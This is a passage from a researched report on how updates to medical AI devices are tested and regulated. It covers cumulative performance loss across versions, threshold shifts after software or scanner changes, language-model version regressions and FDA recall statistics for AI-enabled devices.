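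*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that the FDA's guidance on these plans calls for sequestered test data, meaning cases kept apart from development. The 2022 simulation, in which the developer saw only the results and never the test cases, shows why that may not be enough.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extend the approach to AI systems that propose changes to themselves over hundreds of rounds. They identify three sources of false approvals. The developer picks the best of several candidates, which favors lucky ones. The developer also runs many tests and uses earlier results to design later candidates. Ordinary corrections handle the first two sources but not the third. The team's method, which handles all three, reduced the share of false approvals to zero, compared with as much as 20.7% under other methods. Its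 final models were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

The drawback is that later updates need larger gains to pass. Suppose a developer tests one candidate per round on 2,000 cases, the two versions give different results on 10% of them, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of any error over the whole series. Under the team's formula, the developer can reliably detect a true gain of about 2.3 points in the first round. By the tenth round, after three approvals, the gain must be about four points. Many useful updates bring smaller gains than that, so a developer that keeps its old test set will eventually have to collect new cases.

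It can also be worth reusing data from clinical trials, because a new trial for each version would be slow and costly. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) explains when data from a trial of the old model can help to test its successor. The two models must have the same intended use and take similar inputs from comparable equipment, and doctors must follow their recommendations to a similar degree. The patients in the two trials must also be comparable, but drift can make them differ.

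### Whether makers would release worse versions

Critics of this theory can say that no known maker behaves as it assumes. Makers usually retrain with more data to fix a problem, and a worse product costs them customers. Feng, Pennello and colleagues partly agree, writing that analysts in practice do not set out to overfit a test set. Performance also declines steadily only if most updates lower it. If the true effect of each update were random, averaging zero with a typical size of one point, the typical total change after six updates would be about 2.4 points, up or down.

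Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, simulated a developer who accepted any update that scored better on validation data, across five collections of prediction tasks, including 12 clinical ones. On separate data, 74% to 87% of the accepted updates were real improvements. The rest brought no gain or made the model worse, and these were mostly updates with tiny apparent gains. When the apparent gain was half a point or less, 38% to 64% were not real, compared with at most 4% when it was above two points. A stricter rule, which chose each update on one set of data, judged it on another and required a minimum gain, reduced false improvements to between 0% and 1.7%. On the clinical tasks, they fell from 20% to zero.

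These results support the view that most updates help, but they also show that makers who mean well can still release harmful ones. Makers may also accept a loss for commercial reasons, and Feng, Emerson and Simon give the example of simpler models that use fewer or cheaper measurements. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) found that retraining with a new random seed and two common ways of compressing a model were nearly harmless, but that a third kind of compression, which an engineer might assume was safe, cut accuracy by a median of 14 points.

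The most likely cause of steady decline is probably a deliberate trade of sensitivity for fewer false alarms. Hospitals complain about false alarms every day, but they may discover a missed bleed weeks later or never. A maker that responds to those complaints with each release could give up a little sensitivity every time and regard every release as an improvement.

### What the safeguards require

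Each safeguard works against a different part of the problem:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original version | Small losses adding up | The device loses later gains |
| Comparison with every approved version | Small losses and lost gains | Good updates reach patients late |
| New cases for each test | Fitting the model to the test | A bad version passes by luck after many attempts |
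| A limit on attempts, or one error allowance for all of them | Passing by luck | True losses within the margin still add up |

The last row can mislead even specialists. Balachandran proves that a developer can cover an endless series of updates with one error allowance by giving each test a smaller share than the one before. With a total of 5%, the first test might get 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. Balachandran concludes that this rules out bio-creep in one statistical sense, because the developer is unlikely ever to approve an update whose loss exceeds the stated tolerance. But none of the six updates to the bleed detector causes a loss that large, so the developer could correctly approve them all. Zhang and colleagues warn that "tolerances also accumulate", and suggest comparing updates with a fixed reference or limiting the total permitted loss.

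A strict test also needs many cases. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits and tried to certify updates with about 36 test images per digit and a three-point tolerance. Their procedure rejected every update, even those that were more accurate on average. Balachandran's method asks experts to label only the cases on which the two versions disagree, since the two versions perform equally on the rest. The median audit needed 327 labels instead of 2,906. If the versions hardly ever disagree, the developer can approve the update without any labels. For a bleed detector, however, high overall agreement can hide a serious loss. If one scan in ten shows a bleed and the versions disagree on only 1% of scans, all the disagreements could be bleeds that the old version caught and the new one misses, which would lower sensitivity by ten points.

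Most of the guarantees also assume that the patient population stays the same, but makers often retrain a device because its patients have changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier error limits hold only if the data follow one distribution throughout. When Feng, Emerson and Simon let the ranking of old and new versions shift over time, the BAC policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, against 0.77 for a device that was never updated, because bad versions looked good when they were tested. Balachandran's unadjusted method, designed to be wrong at most 5% of the time, was wrong 16% of the time when the data changed suddenly. Restarting the calculation on recent cases reduced this to 6.5%.

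Drift can lower the original version's performance too, so a maker needs a fixed pass mark as well as a comparison with the original. Someone would have to decide whether to keep that mark when patients become harder to diagnose. Feng, Emerson and Simon acknowledge that their BAC and BABR policies cannot limit errors indefinitely without a large loss of average performance over time. They suggest that full automation may not suit anyone who wants both lasting error limits and quick approval of good updates. Human experts could, for example, do a full review every couple of years, while the maker updates under an automatic policy in between.

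## What experiments and field studies find when models or settings change

Researchers have tested whether updates do harm mainly by running two versions of a program on the same stored cases, or by following one unchanged program while the equipment around it changed. New versions of commercial imaging products usually did better on average. But results got worse for some patients even as the average improved, and the alarm threshold often stopped working when the program or the scanner changed.

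### New versions of the same product

Transpara, the breast-screening software whose line of predicates goes back to a fracture detector, gives each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 examinations from Norway's national screening program, for which they already knew which women had cancer. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at screening, and doctors had diagnosed another 200, called interval cancers, within two years of a screening that had not found them.

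The newer version, which is FDA-cleared, was better overall. It gave the top score to 689 of the 737 screen-detected cancers, compared with 642 for the old version, while the share of all examinations with that score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Barring the update would have left 47 more of these cancers below the top score.

The number of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, from 90 with the old version to 89 with the new one, even though the new version raised 23 to the top score and dropped 24 from it. A program can help most with these cancers, because radiologists miss them. In 20 of the 24 that lost the top score, both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal.

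*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) followed Celsus, a program used in Moscow, as its developers updated it in response to feedback from testers and radiologists. On a set of 100 examinations, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91 and its sensitivity from 62% to 85%. Some of the researchers worked for the developer, and repeated testing on one small set favors versions that score well by chance. But the city's experts also rated random samples of the program's everyday results, and its average rating rose from 63.4 to 72.0 out of 100.

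### An update that moved the scale

Lunit INSIGHT CXR scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The World Health Organization recommends it for screening where radiologists are scarce. Each screening program chooses a cut-off and sends everyone who scores above it for a laboratory test.

Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, compared two versions of the software on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive tuberculosis test. The newer version ranked patients slightly better (AUC 0.78 against 0.76) and generally gave higher scores, with a median of 0.61 against 0.35.

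| Version and cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

A clinic that installed the update and kept its old cut-off would have ordered 570 more tests to find 17 more people with tuberculosis. Resetting the cut-off solved that problem, but the new version was then no better than the old one at the sensitivity the clinic needed. The gain in AUC came from lower sensitivities, which screening programs would not normally use. A maker that tested this update only by AUC would have reported an improvement and missed both the need to reset the cut-off and the lack of benefit at the clinic's required sensitivity.

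Codlin and colleagues criticize developers for giving little guidance on how scores change between versions. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026), a review of tuberculosis products, notes that new versions of two rival programs improved substantially but warns that their scores are not stable across updates.

### Retraining on a new hospital's patients

Retraining a model on new data can make it less accurate on the kind of data it was first trained on. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained three models to detect a collapsed lung, each on X-rays from a different US hospital. They tested each model at the other two hospitals, continued its training on 5,000 X-rays from one of them, and tested it again there and at its original hospital.

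Retraining raised AUC at the new hospital in all six pairings, by 0.075 on average. At the original hospital, AUC fell by 0.176 on average and by as much as 0.268. For example, retraining a model from the National Institutes of Health raised its AUC at a Boston hospital from 0.645 to 0.883 but lowered it on its home hospital's X-rays from 0.835 to 0.691. Neither version would have served patients well at both hospitals.

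The size of the loss depends on how developers retrain the model. Wu's team used only the new hospital's X-rays and took no special steps to preserve what the model had already learned. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to repair declining models, reports that retraining on all past data is more robust than updating on recent data alone.

Scientists at the FDA have proposed a way to tell these effects apart. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, define three measurements. *Learning* is the effect of the update and *potential* is the loss from drift, the two parts of the earlier equation for the bleed detector. *Retention*, which the equation leaves out, is the new version's average performance on the earlier test sets, with older sets counting for less. It shows whether the new version can still handle the old cases.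 In Wu's experiment, learning was positive but retention was poor.

Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements on a small research model that they retrained four times as the source of its X-rays gradually changed. They used 300 test patients at each step and repeated the experiment 25 times. When the model was free to change, its performance and retention stayed fairly stable. When they froze all but its last layer, it retained its old knowledge but performed gradually worse on current patients. Limiting how much an update may change a model can therefore also do harm.

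In another run, the X-rays changed faster, across three sources. The model scored highest at a step where the new test patients happened to be easier, so a maker that looked only at the score would have overestimated how much the update improved the model.

### Adding a test that some patients have not had

An update can also add a type of data that hospitals have for only some patients. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict, three hours after a patient reaches an emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. The old model used triage data and vital signs. The update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. To separate the effect of the new data from the effect of retraining, the team also retrained the old model on the same patients without the laboratory results.

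The test covered 78,475 visits at one hospital, and a repeat covered 100,000 stays at another. Each model flagged the 20% of patients it rated most likely to need admission. The table shows the share of admitted patients that each model flagged.

| Model | All admitted patients, first hospital | Admitted patients without laboratory results, first hospital | Admitted patients without laboratory results, second hospital |
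|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old inputs | 35.9% | 18.8% | 22.6% |
| Updated with laboratory results | 38.4% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Updated, with separate thresholds | 38.1% | 18.7% | 22.4% |

The update caught more admitted patients overall but missed nearly all of those who had not been tested. In a typical test set at the first hospital, it flagged about 38 of 889 untested admitted patients, compared with 167 for the retrained model. Doctors order tests for patients who look sicker, so the updated model learned that an untested patient is probably less ill. That is correct on average, and the update's risk estimates for untested patients were more accurate than the retrained model's. But the update ranks seriously ill patients lower while they wait for a blood test.

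This kind of harm is easy to miss in an ordinary subgroup analysis. At the first hospital, in every racial group, admitted patients with laboratory results did better after the update and those without did worse. A maker that broke down its results only by race could therefore report gains for every group. The largest relative loss was among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The share caught among Medicaid patients without laboratory results fell from 6.3% to 0.7%.

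Separate thresholds for tested and untested patients restored nearly all of the loss with almost no downside. Changing the model itself did not achieve this. Even when the researchers froze the old model and only added a term for the laboratory results, the list caught just 7.3% of untested patients, because tested patients moved ahead of them. At the first hospital, however, separate thresholds caught fewer untested Black patients than plain retraining did (11.7% versus 14.2%).

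### When a better model makes a worse team

Doctors who use a program for months learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with workers who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to rely on a program's advice. Halfway through, the researchers replaced a program that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 85% of the time. If the new program made errors where the old one had been right, the workers and program together did worse than with no update. If it stayed right where the old one had been right, they did better.

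For example, suppose a program is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its user knows which kinds of case it gets wrong. A new version that is right on the same 80 and five more is better. Another version that is right on 70 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20 also scores 85, but it makes ten errors on the kinds of case that the user has stopped checking.

The workers in the experiment gradually learned where the new version failed, so the harm was partly temporary. If a maker released updates often, users would have to relearn this each time. The task was much simpler than medicine, and the workers were not told where the update had moved the errors.

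Developers can make updates more compatible by penalizing a new model during training for errors on cases that the old one got right, but the new model then loses some accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, which improved this trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

Siddappa and colleagues tried a version of the penalty designed for risk scores. It reduced the number of patients whose order changed for the worse, but the model also corrected fewer of its predecessor's mistakes. The model still caught only 11.3% of untested patients, so compatibility did not preserve their ranking.

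Transpara's results allow a rough check of compatibility between versions of a cleared product. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 631 of the 642 screen-detected cancers (98%) that had received the top score from version 1.7, but to 66 of 90 such interval cancers (73%). Radiologists who had come to rely on the old version would find the new one much less familiar on subtle cancers than on obvious ones.

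Larsen and colleagues did not show radiologists the scores, so we can't tell from these results whether radiologists would do worse after such an update. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a British comparison of two versions of a commercial program with a large group of human readers. The newer version did at least as well, but that study did not test how the program influences readers either.

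### Language models that change between versions

A company that hosts a language model on its own servers can change the model without a hospital installing anything. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compares old and new versions on six general benchmarks, across five updates within model families and one larger jump between generations. A new version could be more accurate on average and still miss questions the old version had answered correctly. No warning sign the researchers tested, such as low confidence in the new answer, predicted these errors across all tasks and updates. A hospital therefore could not count on finding the new errors just by checking the answers the model was unsure about.

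*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of six model families that judged search results, found that upgrades introduced fewer new errors as the models matured. It also found that going back to an older version could lose more correct answers than the upgrade had. A hospital that reverses a bad update should therefore expect some new errors from the reversal.

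Medical guidelines also change, so a locked language model can become wrong over time. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical policy. Answering from memory, the models gave 571 wrong answers. Of the 153 that could be classified, about two-thirds stated an Australian rule that had since been replaced. With live web search, every model improved, reaching between 84% and 95% accuracy. A ban on updates would make this kind of error more common every year.

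Comparisons of versions also have to allow for variation between runs of the same model. In the Australian test, two identical runs of one model disagreed on eight of 284 results (2.8%). If a company such as UpDoc replaced the language model in its diabetes app and 3% of test results changed, most of those changes might have occurred without the update.

The version number may not identify the system a patient is using, either. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) reports putting 50 patient questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times each, through both OpenAI's consumer chatbot and its interface for programmers. It notes that the chatbot and the interface can have different instructions, tools and safeguards even when the model is the same.

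### The same program after the equipment changes

A breast-screening service in northeast Scotland provides an example of drift. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* used 55,916 past screenings to test Mia, a program with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European Union rules. Mia did not change during the study period. The hospital's mammography machines were all the same model and initially ran the same software, but engineers upgraded four of them at different times.

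At each machine, the share of women whom Mia would have called back for more tests rose after the software upgrade, from between 8% and 13% a month to between 24% and 39%. The radiologists' rate stayed about the same, at 4% to 7% before and 3% to 8% after, and so did their sensitivity and specificity. Relying on the radiologists would therefore not have revealed that the images had changed.

Mia still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts, with an overall AUC of 0.95, but the maker's preset threshold was already unsuitable for this hospital. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 48% of women, compared with the 5% whom the service actually recalled. After the maker set separate thresholds for the two software versions, Mia would have recalled 13% and found 91% of the cancers detected at screening, compared with 86% for the first radiologist.

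The new threshold that fixed the problem was itself a change to the product. To set it, the maker needed data from more than 16,000 screenings, which many hospitals could not supply. In the United States, the maker would probably need a new 510(k) because a new threshold could significantly affect clinical performance, unless a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covered the change or the cleared device already let users adjust the threshold. A strict ban on such changes would have left the hospital with nearly four times as many false alarms.

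Equipment changes like this are routine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 498 mammography systems in the United Kingdom. Across the country, each model was running two to seven versions of its control software, and some screening units had custom image settings.

Google's mammography program had similar trouble with its threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set the threshold with older data and then ran the program on 9,266 current cases at 12 London sites without letting its results affect care. It would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. A new threshold reduced the program's rates to 6.7% and 10.0%. The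 program still ranked cases equally well, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and new data.

A fall in sensitivity is harder to detect than a rise in false alarms. Only 73 of the 9,266 women had cancer, and the weekly results varied widely even for the human readers. A hospital could notice within two weeks that a program was calling back too many women, as Google's researchers did, but might need many months to notice that the program was missing more cancers.

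Adjusting a program's threshold does not always correct for differences between machines. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran the commercial program ProFound AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. With one threshold for all three, it caught 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. Lowering the threshold for Philips raised sensitivity there to 77.1%, still well below the radiologists' 94.3%.

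The Philips figures rest on only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity with the common threshold could be anywhere from about 48% to 81%. But the program also gave Philips images much lower scores overall, and an executive at its maker said most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A hospital that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one could have lost much of the program's benefit without any change to the program. The researchers suggest that some hospitals may need to stop using AI on certain machines.

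### Programs that held steady

An algorithm's performance does not always decline when its setting changes. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift from 2016 to 2019 in an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. The researchers caution that hospitals with more varied patients, or with practices that change faster, may see more drift.

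Google's larger retrospective test covered 115,973 women from five British screening services, and the program's performance held up at all five despite differences in patients and working methods. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, a study of breast ultrasound, found that some models still performed well after an update to the imaging software, while others generalized poorly.

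*Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* compares results for a program that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs. In three earlier studies at different hospitals, its specificity was between 99.6% and 99.8%, but its sensitivity ranged from 82.5% to 95.5%. The studies with the lowest and highest sensitivity had only about 40 and 70 patients with clots, so chance may explain part of the range.

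Hospitals publish little about what happens after they install a program. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built. They found few reports of practical experience elsewhere. Hospitals have little reason to write a paper about stable performance, so the published cases probably overstate how often drift is severe.

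### How far the results apply to cleared devices

Most of the commercial products in these studies were on the market in Europe, and Transpara is the clearest case of an FDA-cleared one.

| Product | Regulatory status | How the test differed from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Transpara 2.1 | FDA-cleared and CE-marked | Radiologists did not see the scores |
| ProFound AI 3.1 | CE-marked; Wu and colleagues list an FDA clearance for version 2.1 | The program decided alone, though its maker intends it to assist a radiologist |
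| Mia 2.0.1 | CE-marked | The program decided alone, on past screenings |
| Celsus Mammography | Authorized in Russia and CE-marked | Developers updated it during the study |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR 3.1 and 3.9 | WHO-recommended for tuberculosis screening | Most people in the test had X-rays that a radiologist had already found abnormal |

The field studies of drift probably apply well to cleared programs, which read the same kinds of images from the same makes of machine. A 510(k) also does not prevent a hospital from upgrading its scanner. The size of the effect will differ, because American radiologists usually read mammograms alone and recall more women than British radiologists do.

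The retraining experiments apply less directly to cleared products. Wu's models and those in the emergency department study were research models that did not have to pass a release test. A maker that checked a retrained collapsed-lung detector at its original hospital would almost certainly notice a loss of 0.176 AUC and hold the update back. These experiments are better evidence of which checks a maker needs than of how often cleared products fail.

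Little public evidence exists on retrained products. Wu and colleagues traced 416 AI devices through their FDA files up to July 2023 and found that makers had updated 101 of them through a new clearance. Makers reported retraining on new data in only six files and gave the amount in only three of those. Most updates added functions or broadened what the maker could advertise. The count excludes any retraining that makers released on their own judgment, without a new clearance.

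## What recalls and adverse-event reports show

Manufacturers rarely publish how a retrained product performs, but they must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. The agency publishes those reports and its recall records. If updates often harmed patients, some evidence of it should appear there.

A recall is a maker's removal or correction of a marketed device that breaks the laws the FDA enforces. Makers nearly always act voluntarily, though the agency can order a recall if they refuse. A recall can mean pulling a machine out of every hospital or sending out a software patch. Class I recalls are the most serious, with a high probability of harm to health or death, and Class III recalls are the least serious. Device classes run in the opposite order, with Class III for the riskiest devices.

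### How often makers recall AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 search of the FDA's recall database for the 950 devices then on the agency's AI list. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. The team counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a single fault in software that runs on five scanners could count as five. Recalled devices averaged three events each, but a few had many more.

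Makers began 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, which the team describes as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference comes from the age of the products, because a device cleared in 2024 could have had only an early recall by that November. But the yearly rate still fell over time when the team adjusted for how long devices had been on the market. Makers recalled an estimated 3.4% of AI devices in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that.

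AI devices do not appear to be recalled more often than other devices overall. Lee's estimates add up to 8.2% of AI devices recalled within five years. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,246 devices cleared through 510(k) from 2008 through 2017 and estimated that 12.6% were recalled within nine years. Radiology, the field of most AI devices, had the highest share of any large specialty, at 577 of 3,577 devices (16.1%). The comparison is rough because the periods differ.

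A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told the trade publication Healthcare Brew that the department "is not able to confirm" the AI figures. The statement did not identify an error or include other numbers.

Recall counts depend on the method used. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used Windecker and colleagues' data on 903 devices up to the end of August 2024 and reports that makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). Lee's count covered three more months and 47 more devices, but these differences are unlikely to explain all 17 of its additional recalled devices. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) points out that no FDA code marks a device as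 AI-enabled, so researchers must match two sets of records themselves.

### Clinical studies, company type and hardware

Lee's team found that devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Those companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and nearly 99% of the recalled units.

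Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch products quickly. Tinglong Dai, a member of the team, made a stronger claim in an interview with the trade publication MedTech Dive, calling the lack of clinical studies "one of the most important drivers of the recalls".

The data cannot show that clinical testing prevents recalls. The team adjusted for medical specialty and for whether the FDA cleared a device before or after 2020, but not for how many units a company had sold. A fault in a program used at 2,000 hospitals is more likely to be found than the same fault in a program used at five. Private companies accounted for only about 15 of the 182 events, which leaves little to compare. Recalled devices with prospective studies averaged 2.0 events each, those with retrospective studies 1.9, and those without validation 3.4. If testing prevented recalls, one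 might expect devices with prospective studies, the stricter test, to average fewer events than those with retrospective studies.

Lee's model also left out whether a product was software alone or software built into a machine. In the data that Ren's team used, makers had recalled 12.1% of the 239 devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of the 664 that were only software. The devices without clinical studies probably include many machines, because makers can sometimes test machines without patients. Machines can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

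Ren's raw recall figures seem to agree with Lee's data on clinical studies. Makers had recalled 2.6% of the 505 devices with a reported study, 7.8% of the 218 without one and 7.2% of the 180 whose summaries did not say. Ren and colleagues then modelled the time from authorization to recall, accounting for hardware, specialty and other characteristics. The table gives the main hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that makers recall one kind of device at twice the rate of another, other things being equal. Under the model, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying within the 95% credible interval.

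| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval | What the interval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 | Higher risk, of uncertain size |
| European safety notice, no report in the FDA's adverse-event database | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 | Almost no difference, or a very large one |
| Reported problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 | Unsettled |
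| Problem report with too little information | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 | Unsettled |
| Both a European notice and an FDA report | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 | Unsettled |
| Not eligible for review by an outside body | 1.67 | 0.86 to 5.05 | Unsettled |
| Radiology device | 1.52 | 0.84 to 5.20 | Unsettled |
| Summary silent on clinical studies | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 | Unsettled |
| Not eligible to report malfunctions in grouped summaries | 0.48 | 0.13 to 1.09 | Unsettled |

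Only the result for hardware is firm. Ren's team highlighted an association whenever the model gave at least an 80% probability that the ratio was on one side of 1, which is a looser standard than a 95% interval that excludes 1. Missing information about clinical studies counts as a risk factor by that standard, and the team made it a main conclusion. The difference is almost threefold in the raw data, but the model's estimated ratio is only 1.39, and the true ratio could be slightly below 1.

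The model's predictions are also imprecise. For a typical radiology machine with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% if the maker reported a clinical study (interval about 1% to 13%) and 4.9% if it did none (about 2% to 17%). For a machine with a reported use problem, a European notice and no clinical study, the estimate is 49%, with an interval from 10% to 98%.

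Safety notices are also a doubtful predictor because makers issue the European notices to announce corrections, so a notice and an American recall may concern the same event. The model includes whether a notice or report appeared at any time in the study period, even after the recall. The public databases also give little warning, since 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report or notice in either one.

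A newer tool, *PROACTIVE-AI*, predicts which AI devices will be recalled, and its most influential input is the number of patients in clinical trials. Its developers built it on Lee's dataset, so any confounding in that dataset could affect both results, although they see the agreement as coming from two independent approaches.

### Recalls that the FDA attributes to software changes

The FDA records a cause for each recall, and some of the causes concern changes to a product. Chen and colleagues compared the recorded causes for 878 AI devices, which had 162 recalls up to March 2024, with those for two larger groups. The first group was all other 510(k) devices, and the second was recalls whose records mentioned software. The second group largely overlaps with the first.

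| Recorded cause | AI devices (162 recalls) | Software-related recalls (9,639) | All other 510(k) devices (43,100 recalls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 (42%) | 3,103 (32%) | 3,103 (7%) |
| Software design change | 4 (2.5%) | 157 (1.6%) | 157 (0.4%) |
| Software change control | 3 (1.9%) | 126 (1.3%) | 126 (0.3%) |
| Other changes, such as to suppliers, labels or manufacturing | 4 (2.5%) | 212 (2.2%) | 1,839 (4.3%) |
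| Under investigation by the maker | 37 (23%) | 608 (6%) | 4,011 (9%) |

The codes separate out software change control, meaning a maker's procedures for managing changes to its software, but only three AI recalls carry that code. Another four are coded as software design change, so seven of the 162 AI recalls are attributed to a software change. Counting changes of every kind gives 11, or 7%, compared with 5% in each of the larger groups. Chen's team calls the AI share relatively high and advises makers to plan thorough checks after any change. The advice is sensible, but the difference could easily be chance, because with 11 cases out of 162, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

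The 7% figure is also likely an undercount, because makers were still investigating 37 of the AI recalls, a much larger share than in the other groups. In the extreme case that all 37 involved a change, the total would rise from 11 to 48, or 30%.

The larger problem is that a fault introduced by an update can fall under several codes. Suppose the maker of the bleed detector retrains it and sets the new alarm threshold too high, so it misses small bleeds. The maker could describe this as poor software design, a faulty design change or a failure to check the change properly. According to Chen's team, the explanation comes mainly from the maker's own quality system, and the FDA checks that it makes sense. The code "software design" isn't limited to faults in the original version, so some of those 68 recalls may concern updates.

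Lee's team sorted recalls differently, mostly by what went wrong for users. The team counted 109 recalls for diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 for delays or loss of function, 14 for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones. That leaves only two for the fifth category, changes after the device went on sale. An update that caused wrong diagnoses could have been counted as a diagnostic error instead.

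Drift is even harder to find in the codes. The closest code by name is "software in the use environment". Chen's team found no recalls with that code among AI devices and 93 among other 510(k) devices. Either drift has not led makers to recall AI devices, or they have recorded it as something else.

### What older studies say about the 510(k) route

Researchers used recalls to judge the 510(k) route long before AI devices were common. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 through 2009 of devices that the FDA considered capable of causing serious health problems or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) through 510(k) and approved 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Another eight (7%) were exempt from review. Zuckerman's team concluded that the system needed reform.

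The FDA and an industry group replied that 510(k) had benefited thousands of patients and that makers recalled only a tiny fraction of the products, according to Claims Journal's *Recalled Medical Devices Got Quicker Review* (2011). Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* supports the second point. It reports 48,402 clearances from 1996 through 2009, or about 600 for each of the 80 recalled devices.

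A share of recalls means little without a share of devices. Almost all reviewed devices come through 510(k), so most recalls would involve 510(k) devices even if the route were very safe. Dubin's 2021 study put the two routes on an equal footing by following every device from the date it reached the market:

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, 2008 through 2017 | 28,246 | 310 |
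| Recalled by the end of 2019 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Class I recall by the end of 2019 | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

Devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of devices cleared by equivalence, and 7.3 times the rate of Class I recall. The researchers had expected the opposite. A recall rate reflects how dangerous the product is and how closely people watch it, as well as the quality of the review, so this result does not show that the easier review produces safer devices. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk products, such as heart valves and pacemakers, and the FDA more often requires their makers to keep studying them after approval.

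One finding in Zuckerman's data still stands despite this objection. According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices were in class III, the class that is supposed to go through premarket approval. The complaint about those products was that the FDA had used the wrong route.

### Recalled predicates

Two studies in one January 2023 issue of *JAMA* examined whether a device's predicates help predict its recall. This tests the 510(k) route more directly, because the standard relies on earlier devices being sound.

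*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 156 devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) and that had Class I recalls from 2017 through 2021. Of these, 44.1% had used predicates that also had Class I recalls, which the rules allow. Makers later used 48.1% of the 156 as predicates for newer devices. Becker's Hospital Review, in *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*, reports that devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as those whose predicates had not been recalled.

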